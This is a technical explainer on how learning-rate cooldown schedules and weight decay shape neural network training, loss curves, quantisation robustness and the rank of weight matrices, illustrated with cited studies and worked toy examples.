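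Dremov and colleagues compared cooldown shapes in a language model with 210 million parameters, training it with each shape on several orderings of the same data. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer gave models that differed more from each other, but averaging their weights gave a low loss. Shapes that lowered the rate early gave more consistent models, but their averaged weights were further from the best known solution. The best individual models came from compromises, such as dropping the rate at once to 70 per cent of its stable value and then lowering it linearly to zero.

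The final steps of a cooldown hardly affect the weights. In a linear cooldown of 2,000 steps, the last 200 contribute 1 per cent of the summed learning rate. Accordingly, Dremov and colleagues found that their models fitted recent training batches especially well before the cooldown, but no longer fitted the very last batches best after it.

### Why the loss drops when the rate falls

Under WSD, the loss falls slowly during the stable phase and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. It then drops sharply in the cooldown, often to a lower final value than the cosine run reaches. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a gently descending river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, gradient noise bounces the weights between the hillsides, but they move quickly downstream. Lowering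 the rate reduces the bouncing, so the weights sink to the river and the loss drops to reflect their progress downstream.

Two independent weights are enough to reproduce the effect. The steep one has curvature 10, starts at its best value and receives gradient noise with standard deviation 2. The flat one has curvature 0.01, starts at distance 10 from its best value and has no noise. After 200 steps, the average loss is 0.54 at a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 0.49 at η = 0.01, so the low rate looks better. After 1,000 steps, the average loss is 0.27 at the high rate and 0.42 at the low one. The next table shows the average loss after 1,100 steps for different schedules.

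| Schedule | Loss from the flat weight | Loss from the steep weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Constant 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.1, linear decay over the last 10 steps | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, linear decay over the last 100 steps | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1, linear decay over the last 900 steps | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Almost all of the sudden improvement during the 100-step decay comes from the steep weight. Without gradient noise, that weight would stay at its best value and lowering the learning rate would not help. This fits the full-batch experiment by You and colleagues.

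Wen and colleagues suggest that the two directions correspond to different kinds of text. Highly predictable tokens, often facts, would form the river, and tokens with many plausible alternatives would form the steep hillsides. In a toy setting where each token is predicted from the previous one, the model learned the predictable tokens in the stable phase and improved on the uncertain ones in the decay phase. One hypothesis is that large models behave the same way, in which case the "fine detail" they learn in a cooldown would consist partly of more accurate probabilities rather than rarer facts.

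The evidence from real networks is about the shape of the loss. Wen and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line between two checkpoints from the stable phase and found that it was lower in the middle, as expected if the checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley. The loss fell smoothly between two checkpoints from the decay phase. Belloni and colleagues found the same two shapes in a language model with 160 million parameters and an image classifier with 334,000, so the effect is not specific to language.

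A valley of this kind is only one possible explanation. Belloni and colleagues discuss Schaipp and colleagues' finding that a language model's loss curve closely resembles a theoretical bound for convex problems, which have no separate local minima. In the two networks that Belloni and colleagues trained, the loss behaved almost as if it were convex along the path of training. The two-weight example is also convex, and it produces the sudden drop without a winding river.

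### How the weights change in the last phase

The weights move much less during the cooldown than during the stable phase before it. Belloni and colleagues collected checkpoints from both phases and looked for the main directions of movement in each. A single direction explained at least about 40 per cent of the variance in each phase, and this direction differed between the two. This is weak evidence that the movement was directed, because the main direction of a long random walk in many dimensions explains about 61 per cent of its variance.

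Their curvature measurements are more informative. The direction of movement early in the decay phase was steeper than the direction just before it, and the largest curvature of the loss kept rising as the rate fell. The stability limit from the previous section makes this plausible, because at a lower rate the weights can settle in narrow regions that were closed to them before. (The limit for AdamW has a different form.)

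Narrow regions make a network more sensitive to small changes in its weights, such as those caused by storing them at lower precision (quantisation). In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of checkpoints from published language models to 3 or 4 bits per weight and measured the resulting error as the relative increase in loss. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, this error rose early in training, stayed fairly constant through most of the long stable phase and jumped when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, it grew gradually under cosine decay and steeply during a short linear decay at the end.

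That last phase of OLMo 2 also used different data, so we can't tell from published models whether the schedule is responsible. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own models with 160 million parameters and started cooldowns at several points in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The quantisation error after the cooldown was similar regardless of how much data the model had seen. In earlier studies, the learning rate had varied along with the amount of data, and researchers had attributed poor quantisation to the larger datasets.

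Rising curvature is a natural explanation. If rounding moves the weights by 0.01 along a direction with curvature 100, it adds 0.005 to the loss, and with curvature 1,000 it adds 0.05. Averaging the weights of several OLMo 2 models gave a lower quantisation error than any of the individual models had.

These results show that the last phase places the weights more precisely, but they don't show whether the matrices become more concentrated. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation of the steep weight falls from 0.2 to 0.04 during the 100-step decay, which suggests that some random variation should disappear. If the same happens to many weights in a matrix, its noise edge may fall and weaker patterns may become visible. But noise that has built up in flat directions would remain, because nothing pulls those weights back. Computing the spectrum just before and after a cooldown would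 test this. The next section returns to spectra, including the rank of attention matrices under different schedules.

### The two clocks of rule learning and memorisation

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a low rate led networks to memorise first. A recent study of models that generate data found a different order. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models on images of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups. In every group, the number of pixels of one colour had to be even. Since the researchers knew the rule and the full training set, they could measure two times:

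- the rule-learning time, when over 90 per cent of the generated images obey the rule
- the memorisation time, when over 10 per cent are exact copies of training images

After a model learns the rule and before it memorises its training images, it produces images that are correct and new. With 4,096 training images, a diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise) learned the rule after roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The time it took to memorise the images hardly depended on the rule, but it grew slightly faster than the number of training images. If the rule takes longer to learn than the images take to memorise, the model may never learn the rule.

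Wang and colleagues then varied the learning rate and weight decay for groups of six, which is close to the limit of what these models can learn. The learning rate stayed constant within each run.

The diffusion model learned the rule earliest, and also memorised earliest, at η = 0.0001. At rates of 0.001 and above, it failed to learn the rule within a million steps. The paper's accounts of the lowest rate, 0.00001, conflict. The model memorised mainly at rates where it also learned the rule, so these results give no sign that a low rate makes a network memorise first. The second model type, which generates images pixel by pixel as GPT models generate text word by word, also learned and memorised fastest at intermediate rates and failed at high ones.

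Weight decay had little effect on either time in the diffusion model until λ reached 0.01, when the model no longer met the rule-learning criterion. The small effect is less surprising given that the exponent λ·Ση is only 0.1 over the entire run at λ = 0.001, so decay by itself shrinks old weights by less than 10 per cent. The GPT-style model had stronger decay settings. The gap between rule learning and memorisation was longest at λ = 0.3, where λ·Ση reaches 3 over 100,000 steps. Stronger decay slowed both rule learning and memorisation.

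These shifts are less certain than they look, because repeated runs with the same settings differed widely. One of three diffusion runs failed to learn the rule, and the GPT-style model took anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps to learn it. The study also didn't examine weight matrices or test a falling learning rate. Still, it gives a good reason to save checkpoints throughout training when a network sees the same examples many times. The last checkpoint may contain memorised examples that an earlier one lacks, and a cooldown from the earlier one might give cleaner weights.

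### Signs of a badly timed decay

If the learning rate never falls, the loss levels off and fluctuates, as it did in the constant-rate runs of You and colleagues. If averaging the weights of several late checkpoints gives a clearly lower loss than any of those checkpoints has alone, the weights were still bouncing between the sides of a valley in the loss. A short cooldown from the last checkpoint should then lower the loss quickly. Large differences between neighbouring checkpoints also suggest that some of the structure visible in the weight matrices is temporary noise.

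If the decay begins too early, the loss is good at first but then improves little, because the weights barely move. Weak patterns may still have been growing when the rate began to fall. In the two-weight example, spreading the decay over 900 of 1,100 steps doubled the final loss compared with a decay over the last 100. The best test is to return to a checkpoint from before the decay, train longer at the high rate and repeat the same cooldown. If the loss ends lower and new singular values have risen above the noise edge, the first decay came too soon. However, You et al. found that lowering the rate as soon as a network had learned the simple patterns did not hurt its performance.

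When the decay begins too late, the loss is still falling steeply as the learning rate reaches zero, and a longer cooldown from the same checkpoint gives a better result. The length needed depends on the network. Wen and colleagues found that for language models, small changes in length around 10 per cent of training had little effect, provided that the decay did not start just after a spike in the loss. Dremov and colleagues used 20 per cent, and the small image classifier of Belloni and colleagues needed at least 35 per cent to match cosine decay. When training repeats data, the loss on new examples may already be rising before the decay starts, or a generative model may have begun to copy its training examples. In either case, a cooldown from an earlier checkpoint is the better choice.

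## Weight decay and the rank of weight matrices

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same factor at each step, so on its own it would leave a matrix's rank unchanged. Yet matrices trained with strong decay often have lower rank than those trained with weaker decay. One explanation concerns matrices that a network uses only as a product, and another concerns the low rank of the update from each small batch.

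### Why decay removes patterns from a product

Suppose a network uses two weights a and b only through their product s = ab. A product of 4 can come from 8 and 0.5 or from 2 and 2. With an L2 penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squares, the penalty is 32.1λ for the first pair and 4λ for the second. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, ½(a² + b²) is at least ab, and the two are equal when a = b. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without changing the output until the factors are equal. The penalty is then λs, whereas for a single weight s it would be ½λs².

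The two penalties differ most when s is small. The slope of ½λs² is λs, which approaches zero as s does, so even a slight benefit to the loss keeps the weight above zero. The slope of λs is λ at every s, so a product shrinks to zero if it improves the loss by less than λ per unit of s.

The same reasoning applies to a matrix W = ABᵀ. For any two factors,

sum of the singular values of ABᵀ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

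where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two sides are equal if AᵀA = BᵀB. To see that training leads there, write G for minus the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W. Where the penalised loss is at a minimum, its gradients for A and B are zero, so

λA = GB and λB = GᵀA

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ on the left gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the second and multiplying it by B on the right gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. The right-hand sides match, so AᵀA = BᵀB, and the penalty equals λ times the nuclear norm of the product, which is the sum of its singular values.

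Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the local minima of the two penalised losses coincide, provided the nuclear-norm version is held to the rank limit that the factors impose. Their proof requires a differentiable loss but no assumptions about the data.

In this example, the target matrix has singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, the loss is half the squared error, and the weight decay λ is 0.5. With a single matrix, each learned singular value s minimises ½(s − d)² + ¼s², where d is the corresponding target value, so s = d/1.5. With a product of two matrices, s minimises ½(s − d)² + ½s, so s = d − 0.5, or zero if d is below 0.5.

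| | Target | Single matrix | Product of two matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest pattern | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second pattern | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Weakest pattern | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Stable rank | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Effective rank | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.57 |

The penalty shrinks every pattern in the single matrix by a third. The product loses its weakest pattern but keeps more of its strongest one than the single matrix does. At λ = 1, the product would also lose the second pattern, while the single matrix would still have all three.

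Weight decay favours low rank more strongly when there are more factors. If L matrices follow each other with no nonlinearity in between, the penalty becomes ½λL times the sum of their product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For L = 4 this power is a square root, so one singular value of 16 adds the same penalty as four singular values of 1. In ordinary ReLU layers, decay can similarly remove whole neurons, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on the size of its incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights.

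Weight decay starts to push the matrices towards low rank well before training converges. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that, for very small gradient steps, the difference AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks by the factor exp(−2λ·Ση), where Ση is again the sum of the learning rates. At λ·Ση = 1.5, only 5 per cent of the initial difference is left.

### Query-key and value-output products

An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, and each head contains two such products. The first combines the query and key matrices, which together determine how strongly each word attends to every other word. The second combines the value matrix, which determines what information the head takes from a word, and the output matrix, which writes the result back into the model's vectors. Neither pair has a nonlinearity between its matrices, so the derivation applies to both.

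To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues used AdamW to train language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They varied weight decay separately for the attention weights and the feed-forward weights (those in the ordinary layers between attention layers). They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of their total. The rank of both products fell clearly as attention decay increased, and at the common setting of 0.1 it was already noticeably lower than without decay. A vision transformer behaved similarly.

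This measure can miss weak patterns. In the worked example it is two thirds both before and after the penalty, because the pattern that disappears held less than 5 per cent of the total.

The effect on performance was small. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was lowest at 11.52, with decay of 0.1 for the attention weights and 0.25 for the feed-forward weights. Raising attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the feed-forward setting, and raising it further to 0.25 increased perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12. Raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by 0.36 to 0.44, so most of the benefit of decay came from the feed-forward weights. Since some attention decay also helped, the experiment shows only that reducing rank too much can hurt performance.

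The researchers also examined Llama 2, a published language model with 7 billion parameters. In most heads, the query and key matrices nearly satisfied the balance condition AᵀA = BᵀB, and the two sides of the inequality almost coincided. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random matrices of this kind are nearly balanced before training. For two random factors with 4,096 rows, 128 columns and equal variance, the two sides differ by less than 1 per cent. Balance means that further decay acts on the sum of the singular values, but it doesn't imply low rank.

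### What changes under AdamW

The derivation assumes an L2 penalty, which is not equivalent to weight decay in AdamW. If AdamW settles at a point where the gradient g of a weight w no longer changes, then

λw = −g / (|g| + ε)

No weight can then exceed 1/λ in size, which is 10 at λ = 0.1. For weights far below this limit, the condition becomes g ≈ −ελw, the same as for an L2 penalty of strength ελ. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that AdamW can reach the same low-rank solutions as the L2 penalty, and confirm the match in a toy problem.

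In their language models, however, ε was 0.00000001. With λ = 0.1, the equivalent penalty is only 0.000000001, far too weak to explain the fall in rank. Gradient noise, which this argument leaves out, is a more plausible explanation. When noise dominates, AdamW divides the mean gradient by the typical size of the noise, √v̂, and the condition becomes roughly g ≈ −λ√v̂·w. If √v̂ is 0.001, the equivalent penalty is 0.0001, 100,000 times stronger. This penalty still favours low rank if √v̂ varies little within each factor, though it is not exactly a nuclear-norm penalty because √v̂ differs between weights.

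Experiments support the weaker conclusion. A two-layer attention network was trained with AdamW to recall which symbols belonged together. Its value and output matrices approached balance, and with stronger weight decay they did so faster and the rank of their product fell further.

### Small batches and forgetting

A different argument applies to single matrices trained with SGD. Each example contributes a matrix of rank at most one to the gradient of a fully connected layer, so at batch size B the gradients from the last n updates contribute a matrix of rank at most nB. Over those updates, weight decay multiplies the earlier weights by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Once this factor is negligible, the weight matrix must be close to one of rank nB or less.

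Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this into a theorem. In the decay convention used here, a matrix whose overall size has stopped changing lies within a relative error δ of a matrix with rank at most about

(B/(ηλ)) · ln(2/δ)

The bound doesn't depend on the layer's width, the data or the initial weights. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to many patches of an image, the bound has an extra factor equal to the number of patches.

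At typical settings, the bound is too loose to be useful. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, B = 128 and an error of 30 per cent, it allows 4.9 million patterns, far more than an ordinary weight matrix can contain. To get a bound below the layer's width, the researchers trained a network 10,000 neurons wide with a batch size of six and strong weight decay. The bound was then about 7,100 at the same error.

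The theorem still suggests that rank should fall with more decay, a higher learning rate or smaller batches, and that learning rate and batch size should matter little without decay. Galanti and colleagues confirmed these predictions by changing one setting at a time in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. To estimate rank, they scaled each matrix to a standard norm and counted the singular values above a threshold, usually 0.001. Fully connected networks, another convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same tendencies.

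The survival factor exp(−λ·Ση) for the random starting weights predicts the same results, so these sweeps don't show that the theorem's mechanism is responsible. For a fixed number of epochs, a higher learning rate and smaller batches both increase Ση, but this has no effect without decay. If λ·Ση is 1, 37 per cent of the starting matrix is left, and nearly all of its singular values will exceed a threshold of 0.001. With ten times the learning rate, 0.005 per cent is left, and most of the singular values will fall below the threshold.

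The spectra fit this second explanation fairly well. In the two convolutional networks, the singular values formed one group of large values and one of small values, and the number in each group hardly depended on batch size. Smaller batches made the small values smaller and the large values larger. The lower count may therefore largely reflect a weaker random background rather than fewer strong patterns. Runs with different batch sizes but equal λ·Ση would help separate the two explanations.

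### Stronger decay in recent language models

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied attention rank in larger and more modern models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained models with the Llama-2 architecture at 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and with the OLMo-2 architecture at 1.5 billion. Most runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and one group used 140. They varied only weight decay, except in some additional sweeps.

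In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the attention products had nearly full rank at the usual setting of λ = 0.1, by the same 95 per cent measure as before. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the query-key product was roughly half as high, while the value-output product was still close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product hardly changed up to λ = 1.0. Above that, both its rank and the models' performance collapsed. The derivation treats the two products identically, so it can't explain why they respond differently.

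The result at λ = 0.1 seems to contradict the smaller experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues. But the same λ meant very different amounts of decay over the whole run. From the published settings, one can calculate λ·Ση for both:

| Model | λ | Steps | λ·Ση | Start left by decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters (Kobayashi) | 0.1 | about 103,000 | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| OLMo-2, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | about 14,000 | 0.31 | 73% |
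| OLMo-2, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | about 14,000 | 3.1 | 4% |

In the OLMo-2 run with λ = 0.1, weight decay had barely begun to remove the random starting weights. OLMo-2's total decay comes close to that of the smaller model only at λ = 1.0.

Leftover starting weights don't fully explain the high rank, though. Han and colleagues also measured the published OLMo-2 model, which had trained for far longer, and its attention matrices were nearly full-rank too. A penalty on singular values removes only patterns that reduce the training loss by less than they add to the penalty, and almost all patterns may be useful to a model trained on enough text. The models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had somewhat lower rank at λ = 0.1 than either the shorter run or the published model. The researchers suspect that the learning-rate schedule caused this difference, because these models used warmup-stable-decay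 and the others used cosine decay.

#### Results after fine-tuning

Han and colleagues mainly studied plasticity, meaning how well a pretrained model learns a new task. They fine-tuned the models on six reasoning datasets, five language and common-sense datasets, and one safety dataset. The table shows the best decay settings among those tested, and its last column is based on the reasoning tasks.

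| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter models tested only decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0, so their optimum is uncertain.

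In the longer OLMo-2 runs, the pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The models with stronger decay had higher pretraining loss but did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. This advantage also held with different pretraining learning rates and fine-tuning settings.

In these longer runs, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks before fine-tuning fell as weight decay increased, from 61 per cent at λ = 0.1 to 60 at 0.3 and 56 at 1.0. Someone who wants to use a model without further training would probably choose λ = 0.1.

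Han and colleagues propose three reasons for the better fine-tuning results. Stronger decay lowered attention rank, reduced the gap between training and validation loss, and made it easier for a simple linear classifier to identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's activations. They describe these explanations as correlational. The experiments show that decay caused the improvement, since it was the only setting that changed, but not which of its effects was responsible. These effects are hard to test separately because it is hard to lower the rank of the attention matrices without changing the activations.

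### Rank and norm collapse across architectures

Attention products are not the only matrices that lose rank. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* includes a 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues of four kinds of network: a convolutional image classifier, an image generator, a recurrent speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Even at ordinary settings, the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. (The thesis uses the entropy of the singular values without taking its exponential, and divides it by the matrix's rank.)

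The study then compared four decay settings for each network, ranging from 0 to 0.1 for the image classifier, which used SGD with momentum, and from 0 to 10 for the others, which used AdamW. More decay reduced the rank further in all four architectures. Excessive decay shrank entire matrices towards zero, which the thesis calls norm collapse. The setting at which this happened depended on the architecture and task.

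In the worked example, a product loses each pattern once λ reaches that pattern's target strength, so at λ = 3 it has collapsed to zero. A single matrix never collapses in this way, because it keeps each pattern at strength d/(1 + λ), which is always above zero.

In deeper networks, collapse also depends on the size of the weights. Suppose three equal weights w have to form a product of 1. Under very small gradient steps, they grow only if

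w(1 − w³) > λ

With weight decay λ = 0.1, the three weights grow to about 0.96 if they start at 0.2, but shrink to zero if they start at 0.05. Each weight's gradient contains the other two weights as factors, so as the weights get smaller, the gradient shrinks faster than the decay term. Above λ = 0.47, the weights shrink to zero from any starting size.

Depth may also explain why strong decay concentrates a matrix in a few directions instead of shrinking it evenly. The thesis cites an argument by Timor and colleagues that signals die out in a deep network if all singular values are below one. Suppose the squared singular values in each of ten linear layers sum to 2. If four equal singular values make up that total, each is 0.71, and a signal shrinks to 3 per cent of its size after ten layers. A single singular value of 1.41 would instead amplify a signal 32 times. When the weights have to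 stay small, a network can therefore preserve signals better through a few strong paths than through many weak ones.

### Does lower rank improve performance on new data?

Some evidence links lower rank to better performance. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Galanti and colleagues, smaller batches gave lower rank and higher test accuracy among networks that all fitted their training data perfectly. In the thesis, moderate weight decay lowered the rank and could improve performance. The OLMo-2 models also performed better as attention rank fell, at least up to λ = 0.6.

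But none of these experiments changed rank alone. Smaller batches also add gradient noise, which can improve a network in other ways, and weight decay affects every layer and the speed of learning. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal and probably not necessary. When decay was set separately for different weights in the small language models, most of the improvement came from decay on the feed-forward weights, which is another reason to doubt that low rank caused it.

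Low rank can also accompany worse performance. In Loftus's digit classifiers, the input layer had a lower effective rank when the network memorised shuffled labels than when it learned the true ones. Too much decay removes patterns that the network needs, and how much is too much depends on the task. The thesis suggests that a ten-class image classifier may need few patterns, whereas a language model that has to store many rare words may need many. Penalties that act directly on rank offer a cleaner test than weight decay, though they too can change the activations.

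Lower rank is therefore useful for describing what weight decay did to a matrix, but not as a target to optimise. If two runs differ in rank, one still has to compare them on new data.

### Does lower rank make weights readable?

The thesis speculates, but doesn't test, that researchers could extend detailed analyses to more complex networks if each matrix had only a few patterns. Weight decay can reduce the number of patterns to inspect, but halving the rank of a head with 128 dimensions still leaves about 64, and the penalty doesn't require each to have a single meaning. One direction can combine several features if the network can separate them later.

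A penalty on singular values also doesn't make individual entries sparse. If the same rotation O is applied to both factors, so that A becomes AO and B becomes BO, the product ABᵀ and the penalty stay the same. For example, if a product has two patterns with strengths 2.5 and 0.5, a 45-degree rotation can make each column of A an equal mix of the two, apart from their strengths. Individual columns of a query matrix may therefore have no clear meaning even when the query-key product has only two patterns. The SVD of the product avoids this problem.

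The classifier results of Han and colleagues come closest to evidence of readability. Stronger decay generally made topic and sentiment easier to extract at every layer. However, the classifiers were trained on activations, not weights, and with the correct labels. Their success shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the weights are interpretable. Interpretability is easier to check in networks whose solution is already known, and some of those that learn the right rule late in training still have weight matrices of nearly full rank.

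### Signs of too little and too much decay

Decay may be too weak if λ·Ση is well below 1 and the final weights still correlate strongly with the starting ones. In that case, the bulk of the spectrum will lie close to that of the initial matrix, and a longer run or stronger decay should lower the bulk. A large gap between training and validation loss is another reason to try more decay, though it can have other causes. High rank alone is not a sign of weak decay, as the published OLMo-2 model shows.

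Too much weight decay raises both training and validation loss compared with a run that used less. Moderate decay mostly lowers the small singular values, which correspond to weak patterns in the weights, while excessive decay also lowers the largest ones. In the Llama-2 models, a sudden fall in the rank of the value-output product was another warning sign of excessive decay, but a low rank in the query-key product was not, since it often accompanied better results.

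Effective rank and stable rank can't reveal norm collapse by themselves, because both depend only on ratios of singular values. Plotting each matrix's largest singular value and overall norm over time makes the collapse visible. In layers followed by normalisation, small weights are not necessarily a problem, because weight decay there mainly controls the size of updates relative to the weights.

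If only the attention products lose too many patterns, a reasonable first step is to reduce weight decay for just the matrices in those products. If the model will be fine-tuned, the run with the lowest pretraining loss may not end up the best, so it is safer to fine-tune two or three candidates with different decay settings before choosing one.

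## Weight decay in networks with normalisation layers

Shrinking a weight matrix does not change a network's output when a normalisation layer comes straight after the matrix, contrary to what the penalty account of weight decay assumes. RMSNorm, the usual kind in language models, divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies the result by a learned number called a gain. With all gains at 1, it turns matrix outputs of 3 and 4 into 0.85 and 1.13. If weight decay halves the matrix, the outputs become 1.5 and 2, which RMSNorm also turns into 0.85 and 1.13, so the matrix is called scale-invariant.

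An L2 penalty can't favour one solution over another in a layer whose output is normalised. Scaling down all the layer's weights by the same factor doesn't change the function it computes, so the penalty for any solution can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Weight decay still affects how these layers train, but it must do so in some other way.

### Decay as a control on step size

Scaling a scale-invariant matrix W up or down leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to W. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that halving W also doubles the gradient. As in the earlier comparison of starting scales, this change in gradient size affects SGD more than optimisers whose updates barely depend on it. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖W‖² for plain SGD and η/‖W‖ for AdamW and Muon, where ‖W‖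 is the norm of W.

Weight decay limits the weight norm, which keeps the effective learning rate from shrinking. Van Laarhoven made this point in 2017, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues listed it as one of three mechanisms of weight decay.

Experiments on image classifiers are also evidence against the penalty account. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same decay but different learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 for all of them. The networks ended with the same training loss and norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but different test errors. The difference must have come from something about the path they took during training.

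### The equilibrium norm and turning rate

Suppose every step subtracts ηu from the weights, where u has length c and is at right angles to W. By Pythagoras,

new ‖W‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²c²

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖² per step and the update adds η²c². The two balance when

‖W‖ ≈ c·√(η/2λ)

At this norm, an update of length ηc turns the matrix by ηc/‖W‖, which is

√(2ηλ) radians per step

The update length c cancels, so layers with large updates turn at the same rate as layers with small ones. Kosson and colleagues developed this account in 2024 and called it rotational equilibrium.

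With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, the weight matrix turns by about 0.0077 radians, or 0.44 degrees, per step. Over its memory timescale of 1/(ηλ), about 33,000 steps, its direction changes by only about 68 degrees because the turns go in random directions and mostly cancel. If they all went the same way, the matrix would make about 41 full turns in that time.

| η | λ | Equilibrium norm | Turn per step (radians) | Memory (steps) |
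|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.039c | 0.0077 | 33,000 |
| 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.077c | 0.0077 | 33,000 |
| 0.0003 | 0.4 | 0.019c | 0.0155 | 8,300 |

According to the first two rows, two runs with the same product ηλ should learn alike, even though one has weights twice as large. Wen and colleagues tested this with AdamW, comparing a run at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 with one at η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, while the query and key matrices in the layer they examined were roughly twice as large in the second run. In the vision experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues, the best settings also lay along a curve of constant ηλ.

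Without weight decay, the norm has no equilibrium. Once the accumulated updates are larger than the initial matrix, the norm after n steps at a constant learning rate is about ηc√n, so the matrix rotates by about 1/√n radians per step, whatever the learning rate. At step 100,000 this is 0.0032 radians, less than half the rotation per step in the first row.

This difference can explain why runs with decay often have a higher loss at first and a lower loss at the end. In the valley-and-river picture of schedules, the larger effective rate of these runs has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

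### Where the derivation breaks down

Momentum violates the right-angle assumption. Each update contains old gradients that are already part of the weights, so it points partly along W. For noise-dominated AdamW, Wen and colleagues derive a turn per step of

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁) / (1 + (1 − ηλ)β₁))

where β₁ is the share of the running mean gradient that carries over to the next step. At the common value of 0.9, the worked example's turn falls from 0.0077 to 0.0018 radians. Successive turns then go in similar directions, however, so over a thousand steps the matrix moves almost as far as the simple formula predicts. The memory stays at 33,000 steps.

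This may also explain a result that seems to contradict the whole account. In *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, Chou (2025) trained a small vision transformer with a version of AdamW that rescaled the weights after every step, so that the right-angled part of an update could no longer increase the norm. The norm should have collapsed if that part caused the growth, but it hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15 per cent against 77.45 for ordinary AdamW. Chou concludes that the geometric argument is wrong and derives the same equilibrium by assuming only that updates become independent of the weights. But the equations of Wen and colleagues predict that the norm would hardly change, because at β₁ = 0.9 the right-angled part of a single update accounts for only about a nineteenth of the growth in ‖W‖², and the rest comes from the overlap between the update and earlier ones. The experiment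 therefore shows that isolated right-angled steps don't explain the growth, but it doesn't rule out the equilibrium.

The derivation makes other simplifications:

- It assumes updates of constant size. Under plain SGD, a scale-invariant layer's gradient shrinks as its weights grow, and the equilibrium norm becomes proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. The turning rate is still √(2ηλ).
- It treats gradients as noise, equally strong in every direction. A persistent gradient, the part from which the network learns, can turn the matrix faster and in a consistent direction.
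- It needs time. At constant settings, the gap between ‖W‖² and its equilibrium value takes about 1/(2ηλ) steps to shrink to 37 per cent, or 17,000 steps in the example. One of Chou's vision transformers still hadn't settled after 300 epochs.

The formulas also say nothing about which patterns the matrix contains. They describe how fast it turns, not where it ends up.

### Matching the effective learning rate

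If weight decay works through the effective learning rate, a run without decay should learn in the same way once its learning rate compensates for its larger weights. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it without decay but raised the learning rate over time so that η/‖W‖ followed the values from runs with λ = 0.1 and 0.3. The loss curves matched throughout at 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 fraction bits, the matched runs diverged midway. Weight decay therefore also keeps low-precision training stable, which a larger learning rate can't do.

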